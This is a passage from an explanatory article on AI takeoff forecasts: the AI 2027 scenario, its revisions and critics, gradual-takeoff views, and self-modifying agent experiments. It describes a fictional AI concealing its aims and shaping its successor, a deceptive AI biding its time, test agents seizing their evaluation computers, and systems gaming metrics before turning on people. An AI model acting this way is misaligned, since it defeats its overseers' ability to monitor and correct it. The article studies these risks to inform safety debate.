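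Since software provides half of overall progress, it must improve at six times its earlier pace to produce three years of overall progress in one year. Their ranges give about a 60% chance of starting at least that fast, so the full-year result is about what the initial speed-up alone would produce. The loop matters more over four months, because the same progress then requires software to average 18 times its earlier pace. Only about 21% of runs start that fast, so roughly half of those that succeed must speed up along the way.

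They concluded that progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast and might be more than ten times as fast, but would not be 30 times as fast without a radically new approach to AI. That is far slower than the takeoff of hours or days that Bostrom and Yudkowsky considered possible, but still fast enough for AI to move well beyond the best human researchers within a year.

Several simplifications affect these figures in different directions. Davidson and Houlden hold the number of chips fixed, although a company would probably add more, which would speed up progress. They also assume that nobody pauses to understand the new systems, check that they are safe or assess legal risks. Their model treats ability as a single quantity that grows smoothly with effective computing power, so it cannot represent a sudden breakthrough or a dead end. It also assumes that extra thinking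 can make up for a shortage of experiments to a fixed degree, which critics of the feedback loop dispute.

Davidson and Houlden tested two variations of their model. In one, training runs have to become shorter as progress speeds up, which barely changed the results. In the other, AI speeds up research gradually over five years before it automates it completely, which raised the chance of ten years' progress in one year from about 17% to 32%. They attributed the increase to their more optimistic values for *r* and for the distance to the limits. They called the model a rough calculation and did not put much faith in its exact numbers.

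### The *AI 2027* schedule

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a fictional month-by-month account of such a burst. It draws on trends, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The story centers on OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose rivals are three to nine months behind.

*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which a company called OpenBrain develops Agent-3 in March 2027. Agent-3 is a "superhuman coder", which can do any coding task that the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, but research on algorithms goes only about four times as fast as it would without AI, because the copies still have to wait for experiments and are worse than the best people at choosing them. In April, the company trains Agent-3 to follow its makers' intentions, but has no reliable way to check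 whether the training worked.

By June, most of OpenBrain's human researchers can no longer contribute much. The rest go to bed and wake up to another week's worth of progress. In July, the company releases a smaller version of Agent-3 to the public, and in August the US government begins to treat the race with China as a contest over superintelligence.

In the scenario AI 2027, Agent-4 arrives in September 2027. Each copy is better at AI research than any human, and the fictional company OpenBrain runs 300,000 of them at about 50 times human speed. Agent-4 conceals aims of its own and works on designing its successor, Agent-5, to serve them. In October, evidence of this reaches the press, and a committee of company executives and government officials has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4.

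AI 2027 has two endings, which split at this point. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee returns to earlier models that people can monitor more easily. In the "race" ending, it carries on, and by the end of 2027, about nine months after the superhuman coder, OpenBrain has Agent-5, which is far better than any human at almost everything. The story continues for several more years, and in the race ending AI eventually kills nearly everyone.

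AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, a research supplement, explains where the nine months come from. It estimates how long people would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI, then divides that time by how much AI would speed up the work. A commenter on the AI blog Interconnects, who found the scenario aggressive but plausible, put the human-only time from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher at perhaps five years. If AI makes progress five times as fast, that work takes one year. If the speed-up rises steadily from 5-fold to 25-fold as the work proceeds, it takes about six months, the gap between Agent-3 and Agent-4 in the story.

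This method lets others question each number separately, but a mistake in the estimated speed-up affects every later step. The superhuman researcher is the critical milestone because, from then on, human judgment no longer limits the pace.

### How the forecasts moved

*AI 2027* came out after its team's median estimates for the intelligence explosion, the dates they thought it was equally likely to come before or after, had moved past the year in the title. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the story, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had shifted from 2027 to 2028, and that Alexander himself and others on the team expected it later. The team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the single most likely year. Alexander suggested reading the story as a fast scenario, at about the 80th percentile.

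The AI Futures Project later changed its forecasts several times. Its main milestone until late 2026 was the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

| When they made the forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's estimate | Lifland's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 | 2032 |
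| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the median date for a superhuman coder back by about five years, mostly because of corrections to the forecasters' own model. Roughly two of those years came from a lower estimate of AI's effect on research before coding is fully automated. The earlier model had ignored that software improvements become harder to find, and a programming error had exaggerated the speedup from partly automated research. Slower growth in chips and staff added about a year, a limit on experiments added another, and revised estimates of AI's abilities added the last.

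The forecasts then moved earlier again. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that coding agents had progressed faster than they had expected. The evaluation organisation METR measures the longest tasks that AI can complete, by how long the same tasks take people. Lifland and Kokotajlo had thought this length doubled about every five and a half months, and they revised this to four to four and a half months.

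*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added a simpler method. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, a gain of 1 over working without AI. He assumed that this gain would double every five months and that an automated coder would make programmers 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Getting from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. Two other methods, one using task length and one using AI companies' revenue, gave similar dates. Kokotajlo's final estimate was an 80% chance that the automated coder would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030. Lifland's 80% range was wider, from June 2027 to October 2070.

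The largest shift came in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of so large an effect by November below 4%. They all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development.

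They also estimated the date in several other ways. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgment in a straight line gave July or September 2027, depending on whether they allowed for uncertainty in the inputs. Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic had automated gave late 2027, and using employees' own estimates of how much AI helped them gave mid-2028. Among the runs of the authors' full model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027.

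These are mainly forecasts of when the burst begins, and the group has been less certain how long it would last. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance that the step from automated coder to superintelligence would take less than a year and a 60% chance that it would take less than three. The AI Futures Project thinks the deciding factor is "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments and learn from them. In its middle case at the time, improvements in taste alone were not enough to sustain an explosion, because each doubling of AI's contribution to research took 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of its simulations, each doubling took less time than the last, and in 17% the doublings sped up at least as quickly as in the model behind *AI 2027*.

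In August 2026, the group added the time it takes to train new models to its simulation, which made the simulated takeoff somewhat slower. Davidson and Houlden had found that training time made little difference, but they had assumed that training runs could become shorter in step with everything else. To allow for delays that nobody has thought of, group member Brendan Halstead also assigned a 25% probability to a minimum of six months between the automated coder and an AI that matches top human experts at almost every kind of intellectual work.

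By November, the group put the chance of an AI that could automate all office work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. They expected a superhuman AI researcher sometime in 2027, at most a year earlier, so they considered it quite likely that AI would go from taking over AI research to automating all office work within months. They called for an immediate slowdown, preferably an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because companies were not on course to make a superhuman researcher safe.

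### Criticisms and replies

*AI 2027* drew objections as soon as it appeared. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of neuroscience, called it a work of fiction, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report on a *Guardian* article from January 2026. In the same report, the risk expert Malcolm Murray said that AI would need many more practical skills for such a scenario to happen, and that real-world inertia would delay sweeping change.

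The authors accept that they describe only one of many possible futures. They argue that detailed predictions are easier to learn from than vague ones because anyone can check them later. But a detailed story can also seem more likely than it is. If five independent steps each have an 80% chance of happening on schedule, the chance that all five do is only about a third. This affects the date of the burst more than its length, because a delay before the superhuman coder would postpone the later steps without necessarily slowing them.

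In early 2026 the authors estimated that real events were moving at about 65% of the story's pace, and in August they raised this estimate to between 70% and 90%. They also admitted that some predictions were wrong, including one that China would by then have merged its AI projects into one national effort.

The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% figure reflected mostly benchmark scores and the construction of data centres. By the forecasters' own estimate, AI's effect on the speed of research had reached only 17% of the level they had predicted, and the whole scenario depends on this number. One of the forecasters replied that AI companies' revenue had since risen above the story's figures. Revenue shows that customers find AI useful, but it is weak evidence of how much faster research is going. The group answered more directly in its August update, reporting that it had lowered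 its estimate of how much AI was helping at the story's starting point. METR's later estimate supports the forecasters more strongly on this point than revenue does.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published in November 2026, the writer Ramez Naam questioned whether benchmarks represent real work. He argued that they favour tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong, while actual research is messier. His evidence was data on how AI performs at real work inside OpenAI and Google. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's measurements would predict. This comparison covers only a few months, but it seriously challenges the method that Kokotajlo and Lifland used before August. It is less of a challenge to their November forecast, which relied mainly on the pace of progress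 at Anthropic. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam also estimated that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a LessWrong post, criticised the very large speed-ups in the later months of the story. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the slowest part of a process limits the whole. If a tenth of the work cannot go any faster, the whole process can never go more than ten times as fast, however quickly AI does the rest. A commenter answered that the critique should have concentrated on computing power, which AI experiments need and pure mathematics barely does. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that smarter researchers would use the available computing power more efficiently, and that better algorithms had already provided about half of the recent gains from scaling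 up AI. But those gains came while the supply of chips was growing rapidly, so they do not show how much researchers could achieve with a fixed supply.

The repeated revisions also show how sensitive these forecasts are to new evidence. Lifland's median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 within three months, largely because of a single report. METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up at Anthropic were anywhere between 1.3-fold and 3-fold. Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but thought some people were overreacting. He put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and said he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming that nobody slowed development.

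## The view that change will be spread over years

Other researchers expect the change to take years, for different reasons, none of which requires AI to stop improving. The economist Robin Hanson thought that no single AI project would get far ahead of the rest. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected weaker AI to transform the world before much stronger AI existed. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that organisations adopt new technology slowly. Dean Ball, a policy writer who works at OpenAI, argues that people can go on directing AI research even when AI does much of the work.

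### Hanson's many small improvements

In a 2008 blog debate with Yudkowsky, as summarised by Astral Codex Ten, Hanson expected AI to arrive much as industry did. Mechanical gears led to the steam engine, which led to railways. After some decades society had changed, but nobody could name the moment when industrialisation happened. In Hanson's view, most innovation consists of small improvements by many people in many places. He argued that a system good at inventing things would still depend on others' inventions, and that others would soon benefit from its own.

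Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about where growth would happen as well as how fast. Yudkowsky expected an explosion inside one project, while Hanson expected the whole economy to speed up together, possibly by a great deal. In Hanson's 2001 economic model, expensive AI at first does only the jobs where it has the greatest advantage over people, and later does most jobs. Annual output growth then rises from 4.3% to about 40%, so the economy doubles about every two years instead of every 16 or 17. Rivals, customers and governments would grow richer alongside the leading AI project, which would make it harder for that project to overpower them.

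Hanson expected the first humanlike AIs to be uploaded copies of human brains, but machine learning has progressed much faster than brain copying. His point about shared improvements doesn't depend on that prediction, and the weak security of AI companies gives it some support. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), Christiano said that if a company built very powerful AI and held it back for safety reasons, there was a good chance that the system, or the techniques for building it, would leak or be stolen.

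Leaks would keep any one company's lead short, as Hanson expected, but they would also make it harder for a careful company to stop. Several equally capable AI systems protect people only if most of them remain under human control.

### Christiano's argument from weaker systems

Christiano took over as the best-known defender of the gradual view with his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that developers will build AI to be useful, and that useful technologies normally improve in small steps. He therefore expected someone to build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an incredibly capable one. The worse AI would be almost as useful, so it would already be transforming the economy. He used the same reasoning in his objection to Yudkowsky about AI that is mediocre at self-improvement.

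Christiano guessed that AI able to make the economy grow by 50% a year would come years before AI able to double it in a year. People would then already know something extraordinary was happening when the strongest systems arrived. They would have time to test weaker systems, and governments would have time to react. But the whole process might take only a few years, and he thought people could easily use that time badly. Many companies and countries would be involved, so no single careful group could settle the outcome.

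Yudkowsky went through the essay line by line in an exchange with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He accepted that a slightly worse AI would come first but denied that its effects would be only slightly smaller. He asked where to find the company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value.

His more serious objection concerned deception. An AI that can hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators has good reason to do nothing suspicious until it can hide everything, because it would get caught. A small gain in ability would then produce a large change in behaviour, possibly within hours. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI with an IQ of 200 that would need an IQ of 800 to build a decisive weapon. If its IQ doubles every six months, its best strategy is to appear harmless for a year.

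Christiano's reasoning applies best to abilities that customers pay for. Companies have strong reasons to sell a coding assistant that is only fairly good, so the public sees the intermediate stages. Nobody sells an AI on its ability to deceive its owners, and an AI that could sometimes deceive them would try to hide that ability.

Yudkowsky also doubted that warnings would bring an adequate response. He wrote that during the COVID pandemic, US drug regulators kept to their leisurely pace, and rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories once most of their own people had received doses.

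### Two meanings of "slow"

Christiano expected world output to double over some four-year period that would end before the first one-year doubling began. World output currently doubles about every 25 years.

This view can be tested against economic history. In *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano used estimates by the economist Brad DeLong to list how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0: roughly 1,000 years, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15, after which growth slowed. No doubling took less than a third as long as the one before. A jump from 25-year to one-year doublings, without a four-year doubling in between, would be a much sharper acceleration than any on this list. Kokotajlo searched earlier history for the research group AI Impacts and found one probable exception, at the beginning of agriculture around 9000 BC. World output had probably not doubled in the 24,000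 years before that, though the records are sparse.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord instead count calendar time between two levels of ability. Davidson, who led Forethought's simulations, counts from when AI can do 20% of all jobs, weighted by economic value, to when it can do all of them. According to Astral Codex Ten, he predicted that this would take about three years and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. The blog compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous but still far too steep. Davidson was very uncertain about the pace. Assuming that human-level AI arrives this century, he gave about a 10% chance that AI would go from doing 20% of intellectual work to doing all of it in under three months, a 50% chance that this would take under three years, and an 80% chance that it would take under ten years.

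The same future can be slow by one of these measures and fast by another. Suppose AI takes five years to go from matching people at most intellectual work to far surpassing them. At the start, AI adds only 0.01% to world output because chips are very scarce and regulations very strict. Its contribution then grows tenfold every year, while the rest of the economy grows by its usual 3%.

| Year | Output from AI | Output from everything else | Total | Growth over the year |
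|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 100 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 0.1 | 103 | 103 | 3% |
| 2 | 1 | 106 | 107 | 4% |
| 3 | 10 | 109 | 119 | 11% |
| 4 | 100 | 113 | 213 | 78% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 116 | 1,116 | 425% |

The takeoff lasts five years, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord would call slow and Bostrom would call moderate. By Christiano's test it is fast, because output grows by only about a quarter in the four years before the first one-year doubling, which begins shortly after year 3. Economists would see almost nothing unusual until AI was well past human level.

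*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, an online essay, raised this problem with Christiano's test. He replied with a simple model that adds AI output to human output. In it, the dividing line is about threefold growth in AI output a year. If human output is 1, the total is 2 when AI output also reaches 1. A year later AI produces 3 and the total is 4, which is the first one-year doubling. Four years before that doubling began, AI produced only 1/81, so the total was about 1. Total output therefore also doubled over those four years, once ordinary human growth is included. If AI output grows much faster than threefold a year, total output does not double in the four years before the first one-year doubling.

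Christiano thought that AI output was growing faster than threefold at the time, but he expected several things to make the takeoff more gradual. People and AI systems make each other more productive, new chip capacity takes time to build, and companies cannot keep multiplying their investment. However, AI companies might use a large share of their AI for research instead of selling it, so the economy would show little sign of the takeoff. He raised his probability of a fast takeoff, as he defined it, from 30% to between 40% and 50%, with nearly all of it in scenarios close to the line between fast and slow.

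He also proposed using AI companies' revenue to test the dispute early. He said people who expect a fast takeoff think AI will earn somewhere between $10 million and $10 trillion a year before explosive growth begins. If they spread their expectations evenly over those six powers of ten, AI revenue of $1 billion would rule out a third of their range. Revenue of $100 billion would rule out two thirds, so the odds of a slow takeoff relative to a fast one should have tripled by then. One reader objected that his belief in a fast takeoff implied nothing about how much weaker AI would earn. Revenue is good evidence against someone who expected AI to stay commercially unimportant until explosive growth began, but few people on the fast side had committed to that.

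Kokotajlo objected to measuring takeoff by economic growth. He argued that the point of no return would probably come before growth accelerated, in which case the result of Christiano's test would arrive too late to be useful.

### Adoption and institutions

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything, but over decades and under human direction. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products, and the slow process of people changing how they work. For nearly 40 years after the first central power stations opened, electricity had little effect on factory productivity. Owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric one until they redesigned their buildings and their work around many small motors.

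Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes do serious harm. They cite a widely used hospital program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. Organisations learn from such failures to limit what they let software do, so AI would gain power over important systems only as fast as cautious people granted it.

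Yudkowsky agrees that institutions are slow, but he draws the opposite conclusion. He wrote in 2021 that researchers could already design a vaccine in a day and that bureaucracy took up the rest of the time. Regulators can keep self-driving cars off the roads for years, but an AI trying to seize control would not seek their approval. If he is right, slow adoption makes a takeover harder to foresee but does not slow it down. Slow adoption also counts against Christiano's forecast, because weaker AI cannot transform the world beforehand if nobody is allowed to use it.

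Adoption has been quickest inside AI companies, which need no outside approval to use their own models for research and whose staff are good at fitting software into their work. Anthropic released the first version of Claude in 2023, and by late 2026 Claude was writing nearly all of the company's code. Narayanan and Kapoor's examples come mostly from hospitals, factories and other places where change is much harder. Their argument therefore applies less to how fast a company's research could speed up than to the next stage, when a very capable system would have to gain a hold on the outside world.

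Some people expect slower change for reasons unrelated to institutions. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that AI systems with a fixed stock of chips and data could keep finding better software for long enough to produce, say, ten years of progress in six months. He puts the chance of this happening within three years at 10–20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Both men agree that even the lower probability calls for a serious plan, probably including an agreement with China.

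### Weak and strong recursion

Ball wrote in the newsletter Hyperdimensional (2026) that arguments about recursive self-improvement mix up two processes. In "weak recursion", a technology is an important input to making better versions of itself, as when Iron Age smiths used iron to make more and better iron, or railways carried the materials for building more railways. In "strong recursion", a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor on its own. Ball says this has never happened, even with people, who pass on more knowledge with each generation but do not design better brains for their children.

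METR's estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress had doubled applied to well-specified tasks. Ball suspected that human researchers mostly specified those tasks, following goals set by managers, so he saw ample evidence of weak recursion but almost none of the strong kind. He also pointed out that although METR had ruled out more computing power for training as the cause, Anthropic was also using much more computing power to run its AI workers. He thought the acceleration still depended on how much money the company could spend.

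Ball's distinction concerns who is in charge and leaves open how fast AI will improve. He accepts that weak recursion could bring faster progress over the next year or so than anyone has seen, with greater dangers in cryptography, biology and chemistry. He wants outside evaluators inside the largest companies, published reports of incidents and regular audits. He opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI, partly because companies also rely on AI to monitor other AI systems and study how to make them safe. Handing control of a company's research to AI would be a separate decision, which he thinks laws should prevent.

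The weakness in this position is that no company has to make that decision openly. A researcher who chooses among ten experiments proposed by an AI is directing the work, but one who approves 500 a day because the AI is nearly always right directs it only in name, even though no rule has changed. Mowshowitz likewise expects a period in which people drop out of the work as it speeds up, with no particular moment when recursive self-improvement starts. Competition encourages this, since a company that keeps people involved at every step will be slower than one that does not. Ball could answer that audits exist to detect this drift, but they would have to measure how much influence the researchers really have, which is harder than checking that a person signed the approval.

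### What Christiano changed in 2026

In November 2026 Christiano gave a warning that sounds closer to Yudkowsky's view than to his own earlier view. He told Patel that AI had gone from a hypothetical danger to "a pretty severe risk even over the next 6-12 months", and confirmed that he meant the risk of AIs taking over or disempowering humanity in that time. He put the chance over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly above 10% if companies went ahead at full speed. Without a slowdown, he saw about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year.

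He explained his reasoning in more detail in lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026). He saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years," with much of that risk coming after the first 12 months. By a takeover he meant that AI systems would run the world as people do now, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as one person trying to stop the US military. If developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he thought the chance of a takeover would be roughly even, though he stressed that any such number is a subjective opinion.

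Christiano's estimate of speed changed most. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying that his most obvious mistake was that "things have moved way faster than I anticipated". Two developments in the previous two months had changed his mind most: how well AI performed on research problems in mathematics and computer science, and METR's report on Anthropic. He took the report as evidence that progress had roughly doubled in pace, even after allowing for diminishing returns and limited computing power.

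He had also become more pessimistic about how people would respond. In 2018 he had hoped that a gradual takeoff would give governments time to understand AI. In 2026 he said that risk assessment and governance were probably not mature enough for people to notice when things started to go wrong, or to react properly. He wanted companies to pause work on better algorithms until they could protect their systems from theft, because otherwise they might be unable to stop later.

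Christiano did not adopt Yudkowsky's account of how it would happen. Mowshowitz thought that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described a remarkably similar world in 2016. Christiano still expects progress to speed up as companies automate more of their research and so apply more and better labour to it. He also still expects warnings, and said the previous three to six months had shown roughly what one might see shortly before something very bad.

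One of those warnings came when AI agents that OpenAI was testing ended up controlling the computers that ran their own evaluation. In his introduction to the lectures, the podcast host Rob Wiblin summarised Christiano's view that this incident followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt, except that the agents lacked the ambition to take over completely and the habit of treating people as obstacles. The incident supports the 2018 prediction that milder failures come first, but gives less support to the hope that people would then act in time.

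By Christiano's economic test, superintelligence within a year would probably mean a fast takeoff. World output has not doubled in the past four years, and doubling it in the next year would require unprecedented growth. The takeoff could still count as slow if superintelligence arrived in 2027 but took several years to build factories and power stations before output doubled within a single year, though people could lose control long before then.

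### Losing control by degrees

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano described how a takeover could stretch over years without a moment when AI systems rebel. Developers train AI on results that they can measure, and these differ from what people want. A police force may want less crime, for example, but it is easier to train an AI to reduce the number of reported crimes, which the AI could do by discouraging people from reporting them. With weak systems the difference is small, and people notice and correct it. As the systems become more capable, the figures keep improving while people understand less about what is producing them. Eventually people can no longer control what happens, even though every institution appears to be doing well.

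In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues apply a similar argument to society as a whole. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do all this work more cheaply, these institutions have less reason to serve people, even if every AI does exactly what its owner asks.

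Each change would also make the others harder to reverse. A government that gets most of its tax revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters, and those companies can spend some of their profits persuading the government and the public to leave the rules alone. Reliance on oil revenue has already made some governments less dependent on their citizens, though many of those citizens still live well.

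For a long time, people could interrupt this process by taxing AI or reserving some decisions for humans. But they would have to do so while AI was making them richer, and while competing with countries that did not impose such limits. Nobody could say when it would become too late, because that would depend on how much wealth and convenience voters were willing to give up in any given year.

Yudkowsky thinks the world will not have those years. He told Christiano in 2021 that he expected economic growth to stay at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died. A capable AI with aims of its own would have no reason to wait for people to become dependent on it if it could win immediately. But the argument for gradual loss does not depend on such an AI, and the danger it describes would remain even if developers learned to make every system obedient.

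Christiano's 2019 essay describes how a slow build-up could end in a sudden loss of control. Some AI systems may learn during training that having influence helps them succeed. They would behave well for as long as that helped them, and would spread through companies, armies and public services. Then a war, a natural disaster or a large cyberattack could make many of them fail or turn against people at the same time. People might lose control within days, after years of coming to rely on these systems for the things they would need to resist them.

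## What self-modifying software has achieved so far

Since 2025, several research groups have built AI systems that change themselves, and have measured how long each change takes and how much it helps. In most of these experiments a coding agent rewrites its scaffold while its weights stay fixed. A few systems have changed their weights or the process that trains a new model.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

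The best-known experiment, reported in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for a real AI system, so the researchers tested changes instead.

Their run starts with one simple agent. It consists of a language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting files. Each cycle then goes as follows:

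1. The program picks a parent from an archive of every working agent so far. It favours agents with high scores and agents that have produced few offspring.
2. Another language model reads the log of a task that the parent failed and suggests one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that change to its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents attempt another 140.
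5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The archive helps because some changes lead to improvements only later. In the line that led to the best agent, two agents scored lower than their parents before a descendant beat every earlier agent. When the researchers kept only the latest agent, one bad change made later changes harder. In another comparison, the original agent wrote all the modifications, so no agent modified itself. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off. This is good evidence that the agents became better at changing themselves as they became better at coding, although the full version cost about twice as much to run.

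The researchers tested the agents on SWE-bench, in which agents fix real problems that users have reported in open-source software, and Polyglot, a set of smaller exercises in several programming languages. After 80 cycles, the share of tasks that the best agent solved had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

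The improvements were ones a human engineer might make. The agent learned to view selected lines of a file, to replace a piece of text without rewriting everything around it, and to try several solutions and choose the best. Some of the improvement carried over to other tests, but unevenly. The best agent from the SWE-bench run doubled the original agent's score on Polyglot, but the best agent from the Polyglot run gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench.

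### Successors in 2026

In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a self-modifying agent better evidence for each rewrite by letting it compare several of its own attempts at different tasks, or its attempt with another agent's attempt at the same task. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied self-modification to AIDE², an agent that does AI research tasks such as training small models and improving other agents' scaffolds.

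| System | Model inside the agent | Rewrites tried | Average time per rewrite | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80 | about 4 hours | SWE-bench, 20% to 50% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Qwen3.6, 35 billion parameters | 24 | 4 hours | SWE-bench, 68.3% to 78.3% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Qwen3.6, 35 billion parameters | 24 | 1 hour 40 minutes | Polyglot, 50.8% to 93.2% |
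| AIDE² | Gemini 3 Flash | 99 | about 2 hours | Its own research grade, 0.703 to 0.778 |

The rows cover different models and different selections of tasks, so the sizes of the gains are not comparable. The Mendel Gödel Machine's ten-point gain on SWE-bench amounts to six more tasks solved out of 60, and Liu and colleagues could do few repeat runs. The system's gain on Polyglot is much larger, and the scaffold from that run also raised the score on harder, unseen software tasks from 16.7% to 26.7%. But the Polyglot score had reached 93%, so it could hardly have risen much in further cycles, even if the agent had kept improving.

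AIDE² is the best evidence of how gains arrive over time. In eight days it accepted 7 of 99 proposed rewrites, two of them among the first six proposals and the other five spread over the remaining 93. By the end it outperformed an agent that engineers at Weco AI, the company behind the experiment, had developed over two years. Srikanth and colleagues then tested it on four outside benchmarks, including one in weather forecasting, a field absent from the run, and it matched or beat the company's agent on all four. But on two of them, the version from the 47th proposal did better than the final one, so the last two accepted rewrites didn't help everywhere. Two further runs accepted only two and four rewrites.

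AIDE² was less recursive than its description suggests. In the main run, the company's human-built agent wrote all the rewrites, using a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7. Srikanth and colleagues later gave that job to one of the improved agents. It found further improvements, but the results were too noisy, and repeat runs too expensive, to show whether it did the job better than the human-built agent, as an intelligence explosion would require.

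Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the step more directly in *Hyperagents*. Their agents can edit the procedure that proposes changes, which the Darwin Gödel Machine holds fixed. On Polyglot, 80 cycles raised the score from 8.4% to 26.7%, about the same gain as before. They then took agents evolved on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, and gave them 50 cycles to improve a program that grades solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The evolved procedure produced a large improvement and accounted for nearly all of the benefit, while the original procedure produced no improvement.

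So a system can learn general methods for improving software, such as keeping a memory of past attempts and tracking their results. But the original grader scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so some of the gain may have come from fixing that. *Hyperagents* does not claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement, and its agents could not change the language model, the tests or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents.

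### Why the model limits the scaffold

A scaffold decides what the model sees, how many attempts it gets and how the agent checks them. The model still has to write each solution. Suppose it solves a task on 20% of attempts and the scaffold can always recognise a correct solution. With *k* attempts the agent succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − 0.2)^*k*

which is 49% for three attempts and 89% for ten. If the model's chance on a single attempt is zero, it remains zero after any number of attempts. Better tools and instructions can raise the chance on each attempt, but only as far as the model is able to use them.

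Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, ran the same starting scaffold with two models. On Polyglot tasks that were not used in the search for better scaffolds, it solved 22% with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and 57.4% with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5. The search then added 6.4 points for GPT-4o and 7.8 for Claude, averaged over 12 runs each. Changing the model therefore raised the score by about 35 points, roughly five times as much as rewriting the scaffold.

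After two weeks of automatic search, the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, nearly matching the 51% solved by the best open-source agent that people had built around the same Claude model. When the researchers put the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the evolved scaffold, the score rose to 59.5%. In the original scaffold, the same model solved only 19%, so a poor scaffold can hide most of what a model can do.

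These results suggest that a deployed system that can edit only its scaffold would improve rapidly for days or weeks, then slow down as it nears the limits of its model. The Mendel Gödel Machine gained 42 points on Polyglot in less than two days. Even with the slowdown, the gains could be dangerous if the system began with a poor scaffold, because its overseers would have tested it at well below its full ability.

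### Changing the weights

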